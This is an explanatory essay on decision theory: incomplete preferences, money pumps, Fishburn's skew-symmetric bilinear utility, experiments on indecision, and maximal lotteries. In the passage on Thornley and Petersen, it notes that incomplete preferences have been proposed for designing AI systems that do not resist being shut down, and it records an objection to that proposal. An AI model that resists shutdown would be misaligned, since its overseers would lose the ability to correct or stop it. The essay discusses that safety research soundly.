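Several utility functions can represent her more faithfully than one, if we count only the preferences that hold on all of them. For example, the traveller could not rank Bangkok against the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam when the chance of Cardiff was between 0.5 and 0.9. We can represent this with two utility scales. Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1 on both, but Bangkok has 0.5 on one and 0.9 on the other. A lottery with probability p of Cardiff has an expected utility of p on both scales. The lottery is therefore better on both when p is above 0.9, and Bangkok is better on both when p is below 0.5. When p is between 0.5 and 0.9, the lottery is better on the first scale and Bangkok is better on the second.

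Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither state a preference nor call two things equally desirable. In 1962 Aumann proved that if preferences between lotteries satisfy the other axioms, dropping completeness still leaves at least a one-way utility, which compares lotteries by its expected value. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that a whole set of utilities captures a person's preferences in full. If preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity, and every lottery is at least as good as itself, then there is a set U of utility functions such that P is at least as good as Q if and only if

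Σ P(x)u(x) ≥ Σ Q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

Here P(x) is the probability that lottery P gives to outcome x. The theorem covers any finite set of outcomes and many infinite ones. If U contains only one function, the theorem is the ordinary expected utility theorem. U is unique only in a particular sense. For instance, adding the average of two members to U doesn't change the preferences it represents, because whenever both members rank two lotteries the same way, their average does too.

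Suppose that two utilities describe the would-be lawyer, one that gives more weight to security and one that gives more weight to creative work:

| | Security | Creative work |
|---|---|---|
| Law at $90,000 | 10 | 4 |
| Law at $91,000 | 11 | 5 |
| Music | 4 | 10 |
| School teaching | 6 | 6 |

The scales rank law and music differently at either salary, but all put the better-paid law job above the other, which gives her three judgements. Averaging the scales would give music a 7, law at $90,000 a 7 and law at $91,000 an 8. The average is a one-way utility, but it adds a tie between music and the lower-paid law job and a preference for the better-paid law job over music, neither of which she has.

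A lottery can also be better than an option even when none of its prizes is. Teaching is incomparable with law at $90,000 and with music. But a fair coin toss between those two has an expected utility of 7 on both scales, so she prefers the toss to teaching. This could not happen with a single utility scale, because the average of two numbers exceeds a third only if at least one of them does.

The philosopher Caspar Hare raised a harder case in 2010. Say that music with a $1,000 bonus has utilities of 5 and 11. She must choose between two bets on a coin:

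- **Sweetened bet.** Heads gives her law at $91,000, and tails gives her music with the bonus.
- **Plain bet.** Heads gives her music, and tails gives her law at $90,000.

However the coin lands, she cannot say that the sweetened bet has given her something better. But its expected utility is 8 on both scales, against 7 for the plain bet, so the theorem implies that she prefers it. Hare agrees that she should "take the sugar", since she is certain to get a sweetened version of one career or the other. Philosophers still dispute this. The theorem matches Hare's conclusion because it compares lotteries only by the probabilities of their outcomes, and swapping heads and tails in the plain bet doesn't change those probabilities.

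### Telling incomparability from indifference

When a person must choose between options, economists often infer that she prefers the one she chose or is indifferent. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices can also reveal that two options are incomparable to her. Suppose she is offered a job in law at $90,000 or one in music, and might take either. If a law job at $91,000 is added, she will no longer take the one at $90,000, but she might still take the music job. If the original two jobs were equally good to her, the better law job would rule out both or neither. Because it rules out only the $90,000 law job, the original two must have been incomparable.

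The standard Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference forbids this pattern. If she is ever willing to choose law at $90,000 when music is available, the axiom requires her to be willing to choose it whenever both are available and she is willing to choose music. Eliaz and Ok replace this axiom with a weaker one and show that it can support a useful theory of choice. In practice, an experimenter must find out everything that a person would be *willing* to choose, which a single choice doesn't show. When the experimenter can't decide which menus people face, testing whether their choices fit an incomplete preference becomes computationally hard, according to *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025).

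Forced choices between incomparable options can create cycles. The economist Michael Mandler (2005) distinguishes a person's choices, which are complete because she has to choose, from her tastes, which may be incomplete but are transitive. Suppose she arbitrarily picks law at $90,000 over music on one day and music over law at $91,000 on another. She also picks law at $91,000 over law at $90,000, so her choices form a cycle although her tastes do not. This is a poor explanation of the Warwick students' cycles, however, because arbitrary choices between three incomparable tickets should produce cycles in both directions about equally often.

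### What people do when they need not choose

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, compared free and forced choices. They recruited 639 people online and offered them gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb three days later. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Another paid $9 if it was not and $11 if it was. Each participant compared both of these with 25 gambles. In one round, they could answer that they ranked two gambles exactly the same or that they didn't know how they ranked them. In the other, they had to pick one.

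Paying people for a choice they say they cannot make would force them to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from the free round, ignoring every "I don't know", and use those tastes to choose between two other gambles on their behalf. About 39% of participants answered "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons.

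People did not seem to confuse "I don't know" with indifference. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% said they ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. "I don't know" was more common for gambles with very different payoffs, while ties were more common for similar ones. In another experiment with 200 people, where some gambles had missing amounts or needlessly complicated formulas, 76% answered "I don't know" at least once.

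The incompleteness could come from beliefs, but most of it seems to come from tastes. In the economist Truman Bewley's theory, a person has one utility function and a set of probabilities, and ranks two gambles only if the ranking is the same under every probability in the set. Suppose someone cares only about the average payment and thinks the chance of a verb is somewhere between 30% and 50%. At 30%, the $14-or-$2 gamble is worth $10.40 and the $9-or-$11 gamble $9.60. At 50%, they are worth $8 and $10, so this person can't rank them. But 36% of the participants who were certain of their beliefs still answered "I don't know" at least once, compared with 43% of the others. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probability, 37% still did.

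Forced choices violated transitivity 4.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for strict preferences in the free round. Participants also reversed 14% of their strict preferences when they had to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that a reversal may reveal incompleteness that people are unaware of, and on that definition 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. This figure is weak evidence, because someone who reversed one answer in seven by mistake would almost certainly reverse at least one of about 45 answers and so count as having incomplete preferences. Reversals were most common on the questions that other people most often said they couldn't answer, which is better evidence, although mistakes are also more likely on hard questions.

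Other experiments let people put off the decision. Costa-Gomes, Cueva, Gerasimou and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, asked people to choose between headsets and let some of them pay a small cost to decide at the end of the session. About 35% of those who could wait did so at least once, and as a group they chose more consistently than people who had to choose immediately. But people may also wait to learn more or keep their options open. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) lets people either defer or express indifference by picking more than one option. The decisions of about 55% of participants fit utility maximisation or one of two models of incomplete preferences well.

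Nielsen and Rigotti cite experiments in which 50% to 75% of participants chose to randomise in a way that suggested imprecise preferences. But a person with complete preferences may also randomise as a hedge. If she bets on an urn with an unknown mix of two colours, choosing her colour by coin toss gives her an even chance of winning whatever the mix. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, therefore also measured what people would pay to randomise, assuming that someone who values hedging would pay something. About half of their participants behaved as a version of Bewley's theory predicts.

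*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) uses a test that allows for a taste for hedging. Participants could bet that the left or the right of two shapes was larger. For each bet, they stated what chance of winning the same prize would make them accept a lottery instead. They could state a range, and if the lottery's chance fell inside it, they received the bet or the lottery with equal probability.

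Suppose that someone gives a range of 45% to 55% for both bets, and consider a lottery with a 54% chance:

1. She accepts a coin toss between the left bet and the lottery instead of taking the lottery. If her preferences are complete, the toss is at least as good for her as a plain 54% chance.
2. The same goes for a toss between the right bet and the lottery.
3. If she likes hedging, an even mixture of the two tosses is also at least as good as a 54% chance.
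4. But this mixture gives her one of the two bets half the time, and she wins half of those whichever shape is larger. Otherwise she gets the lottery. Her overall chance is 52%, which is worse than 54%.

Complete preferences cannot explain her answers, even with a taste for hedging. Many choices in the experiment fitted ordinary expected utility, but those that didn't often failed this more general test too. Halevy and colleagues also criticise Nielsen and Rigotti's design because its algorithm gives people no guaranteed incentive to answer truthfully and can't detect when someone would rather randomise. In their own experiment, everyone prefers to bet on the larger shape and can be unsure only about which shape is larger, so the results don't settle how often tastes are incomplete.

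### Swapping into a worse position

Incomplete preferences can cost a person money even if they contain no cycle. Suppose she holds the offer of law at $91,000. A recruiter offers to exchange it for music, and she agrees because music is not worse. The recruiter then offers law at $90,000 in exchange for music, and she agrees for the same reason. She now has law at $90,000, although she could have kept it at $91,000.

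This differs from the money pump that works against careful people with cyclic preferences, because she could have refused either exchange without giving up anything she preferred. The argument shows only that her preferences *permit* a bad sequence of choices, so a rule for choosing between incomparable options might be enough to prevent it.

Under a rule Bewley proposed, she keeps what she has unless she strictly prefers the alternative, so she declines music and keeps law at $91,000. But Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that this rule can make her miss a gain. Suppose she has law at $90,000 and can exchange it for music, then exchange music for law at $91,000. She doesn't prefer music to law at $90,000, so she declines the first exchange and never gets the higher salary. The rule also doesn't apply to someone with two offers and no job.

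Another reply is that a career is worth choosing only if one sticks to it, so the reasons for choosing either career are also reasons not to keep switching. Chang adds that a person can commit to one of two options that are on a par, which gives her a new reason to keep it. This suits careers and friendships better than gambles, which don't require commitment. Broome doubts that choosing always creates value. He suggests that choosing music over law at $91,000 also means choosing it over any worse-paid law job. Someone who chooses music may later change her mind and end up worse off, but she is not irrational as long as she disowns the earlier choice.

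### Remembering what one has rejected

Thornley turns a similar idea into a general policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. After giving up law at $91,000, she may keep music but may not take law at $90,000. Thornley proposes this in reply to a common argument in AI safety writing that a capable artificial agent must maximise expected utility or else pursue strategies worse than others available to it. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, accept that conclusion for agents with incomplete preferences.

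The policy would be less attractive if it sometimes required her to act against her preferences. Thornley proves that it doesn't, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which exchanges are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she can take A now or choose later between B and C. She turns A down only if B or C is no worse than A. If she turns A down and B is worse than A, the policy requires her to choose C. This would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A by transitivity, so she would not have turned A down.

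The proof does not extend to cyclic preferences, because the student in Gustafsson's example could avoid the pump only by refusing a ticket she preferred, whereas the would-be lawyer only has to choose between options her preferences allow.

Gustafsson nevertheless holds that money pumps show that rationality requires completeness. Thornley's policy breaks Gustafsson's rule that only the options still ahead matter. Two people who have music and are offered law at $90,000 face the same options, but the policy forbids the exchange only for the one who has turned down a better law job. Gustafsson also argues that a person should avoid a position where she might make herself worse off and cannot make herself better off. But if she can rely on herself to refuse the bad exchange, it isn't clear why she should avoid the position. Rejecting his rule seems easier to justify here than for cyclic preferences,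 since she uses her memory only to choose when she has no preference, never to overrule one.

Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. They therefore don't apply to someone who prefers A to B and B to C but finds A and C incomparable. The money-pump argument against a full cycle, in which someone also prefers C to A, still applies because it uses only strict preferences.

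If we drop the assumption that she knows what is coming, the policy can rule out every option she has. Suppose she turns down law at $91,000 for an orchestra, which then closes, and her only options are law at $90,000 and unemployment. Both are worse than what she turned down, so the policy forbids both. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, avoids this by comparing whole plans, which can include instructions such as "join the orchestra, and take the law job if it closes". An agent following Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, considers the plans acceptable now and rules out any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The result holds without full transitivity, as long as no chain of "at least as good as" judgements containing a strict preference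 returns to its start.

Under rules like this, her past choices narrow what she may do later, but her preferences remain incomplete. After she exchanges law at $91,000 for music, she refuses law at $90,000, as she would if she preferred music to both. But if the firm unexpectedly offers $92,000, she may accept or decline, whereas someone who had been indifferent between music and law at $91,000 would have to accept. Petersen proves that for agents who don't foresee all their options, this narrowing doesn't happen if no new options appear, and that otherwise the number of mutually incomparable options bounds it.

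Petersen compares agents who do foresee their options to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. A commenter on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* objects that this merely moves the completion of preferences to the first step. The objection matters because Petersen has in mind Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. If the agent settles everything when it picks its first plan, the proposal depends on how it makes that pick, which its preferences alone don't determine.

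## How did Fishburn measure preferences that need not be transitive?

A set of utility functions can represent someone who finds two careers incomparable, but not someone with a cycle like the Warwick students'. Each function in the set ranks the options transitively, so the strict preferences on which they all agree are transitive too. To measure cyclic preferences, Fishburn went back to a single function but applied it to pairs. It gives each pair of lotteries p and q a number φ(p, q), the preference margin of p over q, and the person prefers p to q exactly when this number is positive. The function has two properties:

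- **Skew-symmetry.** φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q), so reversing the pair changes the sign. The margin of a lottery over itself is therefore zero.
- **Bilinearity.** The margin between two lotteries is an average of the margins between their outcomes: φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y), where the sum covers every pair of outcomes x and y.

Here p(x)q(y) is the probability that p yields x and q yields y when the two draws are independent. Once we know the margins between outcomes, we can calculate the margin between any two lotteries. Fishburn called φ a skew-symmetric bilinear, or SSB, utility. Fishburn (1988) acknowledges in *Expected Utility* that Germain Kreweras had suggested the same form in 1961. Fishburn's own contribution, in *Nontransitive measurable utility*, was to work out which preferences this form can represent.

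### Cyclic lotteries from ranked prizes

Take three lotteries, each of which gives an equal chance of three cash prizes, in tens of pounds:

- A: 2, 4 or 9
- B: 1, 6 or 8
- C: 3, 5 or 7

Suppose someone always prefers more money, but cares only about which of two prizes is larger, not by how much. Then φ(x, y) is 1 when x is the larger prize and −1 when x is the smaller. To compare A with B, we go through the nine equally likely pairs of prizes. A's 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, while A's 9 beats all three of B's prizes, so A wins in five cases and loses in four. The margin φ(A, B) is 5/9 − 4/9 = 1/9. B also beats C in five of the nine cases, and C beats A in five. This person therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although their preferences between the prizes themselves are transitive.

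This is the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, on which Butler and Pogrebna based the lotteries in their Warwick experiment. Brandl and Brandt give a cycle with only four ranked outcomes, so nine prizes aren't necessary.

Other people may care about the size of the difference. If a prize is better by d, they could give it a margin of d or d² instead of 1:

| Margin for a prize better by d | φ(A, B) | φ(B, C) | φ(C, A) | Resulting preferences |
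|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | indifferent between all three |
| d² | 4/3 | −4/3 | −4/3 | A over C, C over B, A over B |

With a margin of d, only the average prize matters, and all three lotteries average 5. With d², large differences count disproportionately, so A benefits from its prize of 9. An SSB utility therefore allows cycles but does not require them.

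### The three axioms

Fishburn started from a person's strict preferences between lotteries, writing p ≻ q when the person prefers p to q. If the person prefers neither lottery, Fishburn treated the person as indifferent between them, written p ~ q. The lottery λp + (1 − λ)q gives p with probability λ and q otherwise. The axioms apply to all lotteries p, q and r and to every λ strictly between 0 and 1.

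1. **Continuity.** If p ≻ q and q ≻ r, then q ~ αp + (1 − α)r for some α strictly between 0 and 1.
2. **Convexity.** If p ≻ q, and either p ≻ r or p ~ r, then p ≻ λq + (1 − λ)r. The same holds with every preference reversed. If p ~ q and p ~ r, then p ~ λq + (1 − λ)r.
3. **Symmetry.** Suppose that p ≻ q, q ≻ r, p ≻ r and q ~ ½p + ½r. Then λp + (1 − λ)r ~ ½p + ½q if and only if λr + (1 − λ)p ~ ½r + ½q.

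Continuity rules out infinitely bad outcomes. Someone violates it if they prefer £2 to £1 and £1 to death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the extra pound. The axiom places no condition on how p compares with r, so it applies to cycles as well.

Convexity, which Fishburn originally called dominance, replaces independence. If a lottery is better than each of two others, it is also better than any mixture of them. This rules out preferring a coin toss between two lotteries to each of the lotteries.

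We can illustrate symmetry with the traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok and an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam. We ask her what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, would be as good as an even chance of Cardiff or Bangkok. Under independence she must answer 75%, because we can replace Bangkok with the even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam. Under symmetry she can answer 80%, but then she must find an even chance of Amsterdam or Bangkok as good as the same 80% chance of Amsterdam, with Cardiff otherwise.

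In a 1984 paper that Brandl and Brandt quote, Fishburn wondered whether to regard this assumption "more as a convention than a testable hypothesis". The traveller's answers suggest that it is at least partly a testable hypothesis, since an experimenter could ask both questions and find that the answers don't match.

None of the three axioms requires that p ≻ r whenever p ≻ q and q ≻ r. Fishburn proved that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some SSB utility φ represents them. The function is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. For example, 10φ represents the same preferences, but adding a constant to φ or squaring the margins would not give another SSB utility for them.

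### What the margins measure

Economists after von Neumann and Morgenstern called utility "measurable" when its numbers carried more information than a ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, like temperatures in Celsius. Preference margins are more like lengths, because only their unit is arbitrary and zero always means that neither lottery is preferred. It therefore makes sense to say that one margin is three times another.

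The traveller's answers are enough to find hers. Because she is indifferent between Bangkok and an even chance of the other two cities, the margin of Cardiff over Bangkok equals that of Bangkok over Amsterdam. We can set both to 1. Let m be the margin of Cardiff over Amsterdam. She was also indifferent between an 80% chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam) and an even chance of Cardiff or Bangkok, so bilinearity gives

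0.8 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 × m − 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0,

and m = 3. If she had said 75% instead of 80%, m would have been 2, the sum of the two smaller margins.

The same method works inside a cycle. Take a student who prefers the likely ticket to the long shot, the long shot to the sure ticket, and the sure ticket to the likely one:

1. She is indifferent between the long shot and a lottery that gives the likely ticket with probability 2/5 and the sure ticket otherwise. Her margin for likely over long shot is then 3/2 times her margin for long shot over sure. Call them 3 and 2.
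2. She is indifferent between the sure ticket and a lottery that gives the long shot with probability 2/3 and the likely ticket otherwise. Her margin for sure over likely is then 4.
3. The theory now predicts that she is indifferent between the likely ticket and a lottery that gives the sure ticket with probability 3/7 and the long shot otherwise, because 3/7 × 4 = 4/7 × 3.

If her third answer is clearly different, no SSB utility can represent her preferences. So the theory permits cycles but still makes predictions about someone who has one.

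If one preference has a margin of 4 and another has a margin of 2, the numbers describe how she trades one off against the other when probabilities are involved, not how much more strongly she feels about the first. Fishburn makes the same point about von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. Their axioms refer only to preferences between lotteries, whereas Bernoulli thought of utility as an amount of satisfaction that exists apart from any risk.

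### Why the axioms are enough

With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle whose corners are the outcomes. A point closer to a corner gives that outcome a higher probability. The proof then has four steps, leaving aside some complications with lotteries that are best or worst:

1. Choose a lottery q. By continuity and convexity, the lotteries indifferent to q form a straight line through q, with the better lotteries on one side and the worse ones on the other. With more outcomes, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.
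2. For any such line there is a linear function that is positive on the better side, zero on the line and negative on the worse side. Let φ(p, q) be its value at p. Because it is linear, its value at p is the average of its values at p's outcomes.
3. After we do this for every q, φ(p, q) has the right sign for every pair. But each q has its own arbitrary unit, so φ(p, q) and φ(q, p) may differ in size. We can choose the units so that they match for p and q and also for q and r. This leaves no freedom to adjust p and r, and without symmetry these might not match. Symmetry ensures that they do.
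4. Since φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p) and φ is linear in the first lottery, it must also be linear in the second.

The triangle also shows how cycles arise. Brandl and Brandt explain that, under symmetry, the indifference lines are either parallel or all pass through one point. Suppose she isn't indifferent between any two of the three outcomes. If the lines are parallel, she maximises expected utility. If they meet at a point outside the triangle, her preferences are still transitive. If that point is inside the triangle, the outcomes form a cycle, and she finds the lottery at that point neither better nor worse than any other.

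### Expected utility and weighted linear utility

Expected utility is the special case in which every margin is a difference between two utilities, φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). The margin between two lotteries is then the difference between their expected utilities. Fishburn shows that this happens exactly when margins add up, meaning that φ(p, q) + φ(q, r) = φ(p, r) for all lotteries p, q and r. The traveller's margins don't add up, because 1 + 1 is not 3, so she doesn't maximise expected utility.

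Her preferences are transitive, however. If we add full transitivity to Fishburn's three axioms, the margin takes the form

φ(p, q) = u(p)w(q) − u(q)w(p),

where u and w are both linear. This is the weighted linear utility that Chew Soo Hong and Kenneth MacCrimmon had introduced in 1979. If w is always positive, we can divide by it, and the person prefers p to q when u(p)/w(p) is greater than u(q)/w(q). Each lottery has a single number again. It is an average of the values of the outcomes, but each outcome has a weight as well as a probability.

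We can give Cardiff a value of 3 for the traveller, Bangkok 1.5 and Amsterdam 0, with weights of 1, 2/3 and 1. An even chance of Cardiff or Bangkok is then worth (3 × 1 + 1.5 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 2.4. An 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam is also worth 2.4, which matches her answer.

The weights can explain common violations of independence. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that Fishburn describes, most of the 95 participants preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Expected utility can't explain both preferences, because the second pair is the first with the chances of winning divided by four. But suppose that winning nothing has a value of 0 and a weight of 2, while $3,000 and $4,000 have values of 10 and 14 and weights of 1. The certain $3,000 is then worth 10 and the 80%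 chance of $4,000 only 9.3. In the second pair, the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 1.56 and the 25% chance of $3,000 is worth 1.43.

Nakamura (2000), in *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles*, showed that SSB preferences with no cycle of three lotteries are weighted linear, provided no lottery is indifferent to all the others. Indifference is then transitive without a separate assumption.

Some preferences need the more general theory. In Fishburn's example of a preference reversal, someone prefers a 90% chance of $30 to a 30% chance of $100, but would sell the first for $25 and the second for no less than $27. If her selling price is the amount she finds as good as the lottery, and she prefers $27 to $25, then assigning one number to each lottery cannot represent her preferences. According to Fishburn's *SSB utility theory* (1984), an SSB utility can represent them, and the theory also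 keeps the main results about stochastic dominance, including that raising the chance of larger prizes makes a lottery better.

### Uncertain states and regret

So far, φ has compared lotteries as if their draws were independent, but the prizes often depend on the same event. Fishburn's four acts, for example, are identical as lotteries, so the margin between any two is zero. Yet Act 1 pays $1,000 more than Act 2 in three of the four states and $3,000 less in the fourth, and people may prefer either one.

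To allow for this, Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, compare the acts in each state separately. The person prefers an act f to an act g exactly when

Σ π(s) φ(f(s), g(s)) > 0,

where π(s) is the probability she gives to state s and f(s) is what f yields in that state. (With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum.) She therefore prefers Act 1 to Act 2 if three times the margin for $1,000 more is greater than the margin for $3,000 more. If margins are proportional to the difference in money, the two sides are equal. If they grow faster, she prefers Act 2.

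Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, had proposed the same formula in 1982 as a psychological theory of regret. In their theory, φ combines how much someone likes an outcome with her regret or relief when she compares it with what the other act would have given her. Fishburn instead derived the formula from preferences alone in *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989). He took the axioms Leonard Savage had used for expected utility, weakened the requirement that preferences be ordered, and added one of Savage's other principles as an explicit axiom. The probabilities are unique, and Fishburn notes that φ is again unique up to a positive multiplier. For independent lotteries, regret theory and SSB theory coincide.

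This model keeps one of Savage's more controversial principles. If two acts give the same outcome in some state, that state contributes zero to the sum, whatever the outcome is. Daniel Ellsberg's example shows why some people object. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $1,000 on red than on black, but would rather win it on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Yellow pays nothing either way in the first choice and $1,000 either way in the second, so the model ignores it in both. The first preference then implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the opposite. Allowing cycles doesn't solve this problem, which comes from representing beliefs by ordinary probabilities.

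### Do people compare lotteries bilinearly?

Bilinearity implies betweenness, which experiments can test without looking for cycles. If someone prefers p to q, she must prefer p to any mixture of the two, and the mixture to q. This holds because the margin of p over λp + (1 − λ)q is (1 − λ)φ(p, q), which is positive. Anyone who strictly prefers a coin toss between two lotteries to either lottery alone violates betweenness. Many participants in the experiments on imprecise preferences chose to randomise. Their choices are consistent with bilinearity if they were indifferent, but not if they would have paid for the coin toss.

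A second difficulty is that Fishburn's theory can't describe a person who doesn't notice small differences in probability, although this was Tversky's explanation for cycles. Brandl and Brandt describe someone who prefers one chance of a prize to another only if the first is above two thirds and the second is below one third. She prefers a 90% chance to a 10% chance, but is indifferent between 90% and 50%. Fishburn's convexity axiom then requires her to prefer 90% to everything between 10% and 50%, but she is indifferent between 90% and 40%.

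An SSB utility can still reproduce the cycle in Tversky's gambles, but only with strange margins. Suppose the margins of $5.00 and $4.75 over nothing are 5 and 4.75. For someone to prefer a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 8/24 chance of $4.75, her margin for $5.00 over $4.75 must be more than 1.5. But then she would also prefer a 76% chance of $5.00 to $4.75 for certain, and hardly anyone would choose that. Fishburn and Nakamura later developed a version in which a person has a preference only when the margin exceeds a fixed threshold.

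The evidence on regret is mixed. *Risky Decision Making* (2016) reports that experimenters tested for the cycles regret theory predicts and did not find them. The Warwick students' choices did cycle in the predicted direction, but the lotteries were designed to produce cycles. A lack of cycles doesn't refute SSB theory, which includes transitive preferences as special cases, but it does mean that weighted linear utility may work just as well for many choices.

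### What a margin of zero can hide

Fishburn's convention records both ties and incomparable options as φ = 0. This hides the difference between them and leads to wrong predictions. The would-be lawyer finds school teaching incomparable both with law at $90,000 and with music, but prefers a coin toss between law and music to teaching. With both incomparable pairs recorded as zero, bilinearity gives the coin toss a margin over teaching of ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0, which wrongly predicts no preference between the coin toss and teaching.

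The zeros can also imply a preference that she doesn't have. She prefers law at $91,000 to law at $90,000, and can't compare music with law at $90,000. If we assign zero to the incomparable pair, a coin toss between law at $91,000 and music has a positive margin over law at $90,000. But on her two scales the coin toss scores 7.5 for security and 7.5 for creative work, while law at $90,000 scores 10 and 4, so she can't rank them. Her preferences violate Fishburn's convexity axiom in both cases, so an SSB utility can't represent them even if we record "neither" as a tie.

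*Bilinear utility and a threshold structure for nontransitive preferences* partly allows for imprecise preferences by dropping skew-symmetry. The function φ is still bilinear, but φ(p, q) and φ(q, p) can both be negative, in which case the person prefers neither lottery. A reviewer interprets the change as allowing for people who can't discriminate precisely between lotteries, which is different from finding the lotteries incomparable.

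Even when every pair of outcomes is comparable, a margin of zero may mean only that opposite preferences cancel out. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) considers someone who prefers b to a and a to c, with equal margins, and is indifferent between b and c. An even chance of b or c has a margin of zero over a, because b is better than a and c is worse by the same amount. It also has a margin of zero over b and over c, and therefore over every lottery, so she counts as indifferent between it and any other lottery despite her strict preferences between a and each of its possible outcomes.

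Such indifference matters when lotteries decide who gets what. Becker and colleagues add two people who both rank the objects a, b, c in that order, and ask how to randomly assign one object to each of the three people. They prove that every random assignment either leaves someone preferring another person's lottery to their own or can be changed to make someone better off without making anyone worse off. With expected utility, there is always a random assignment that avoids both problems.

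## Is there a best choice when preferences are cyclic?

The student prefers the likely ticket to the long shot by a margin of 3, the long shot to the sure ticket by 2, and the sure ticket to the likely one by 4, so no ticket is best. Suppose she can also choose a lottery that gives her the likely ticket with probability 2/9, the long shot with probability 4/9 and the sure ticket with probability 3/9. Its margin over the likely ticket is 3/9 × 4 − 4/9 × 3, which is zero. Its margins over the other two tickets are also zero. By bilinearity, its margin over any mixture of the three is then zero too, so she prefers no ticket or mixture to this lottery.

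A maximal lottery is a lottery that no other lottery beats. Every SSB utility over finitely many outcomes has at least one if all mixtures are available.

### Preferences as a game

The proof treats the margins as payments in a game. Two players each secretly choose a ticket. If the first chooses x and the second chooses y, the second pays the first φ(x, y) pounds, or receives money if the number is negative. Both may choose at random. If the first uses lottery p and the second uses q, the average payment is φ(p, q), because φ is bilinear. Like rock-paper-scissors, the game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric, because swapping the players only changes who pays whom.

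Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has a value v. The first player has a lottery that wins at least v on average whatever the second does, and the second has a lottery that never loses more than v on average. Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, gives a short argument that v is zero when the game is symmetric:

max_p min_q φ(p, q) = min_q max_p φ(p, q) = −max_q min_p φ(q, p)

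The left side is v, the most the first player can guarantee. The first equality is von Neumann's minimax theorem, and the second follows from skew-symmetry. The right side is −v, because it is the negative of the left side with p and q swapped. So v = −v, and therefore v = 0. This means the first player has a lottery p with φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q, so no q is preferred to p.

This argument requires mixtures but not transitivity. Brandl and Brandt point to a more general theorem that Hugo Sonnenschein published in 1971, which doesn't need Fishburn's symmetry axiom either. If preferences are continuous and convex, every closed set of lotteries that contains all mixtures of its members has a lottery that no other member beats.

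### Three options in a cycle

With three options, we can find the lottery by hand. Suppose A beats B by a margin of x, B beats C by y, and C beats A by z. Any single option loses to another, and a mixture of only two loses to one of them, so all three need some weight. The lottery's margin over itself is zero, and it is the weighted average of the lottery's margins over A, B and C. None of those margins can be negative, so all three must be zero.

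Against A, the lottery gains z when it yields C and loses x when it yields B. The weight of C times z must therefore equal the weight of B times x. Against B, the weight of A times x must equal the weight of C times y. The solution is

weight of A : weight of B : weight of C = y : z : x.

Each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the *other two*.

Brandl and Brandt apply this to 100 delegates who must divide a national budget between education, transport, health and the military. Four parties have each made a proposal, and the delegates rank them as follows:

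| Delegates | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | A | B | C | D |
| 20 | B | A | C | D |
| 45 | C | A | D | B |
| 10 | D | B | C | A |

The group's margin for A over B is the number of delegates who prefer A minus the number who prefer B, which is 70 − 30 = 40. B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. D loses to A and C by 80 each but beats B by 10. Whichever proposal the delegates adopt, a majority would rather have a different one.

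Without D, the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 10 : 10 : 40, or 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. This mixture beats D by an average of 1/6 × 80 − 1/6 × 10 + 2/3 × 80 = 65, so leaving D out was right. C needs its large share even though it loses to B and only just beats A. If C had less than four times B's weight, a rival who proposed A would win on average, because A beats B by 40 and loses to C by only 10.

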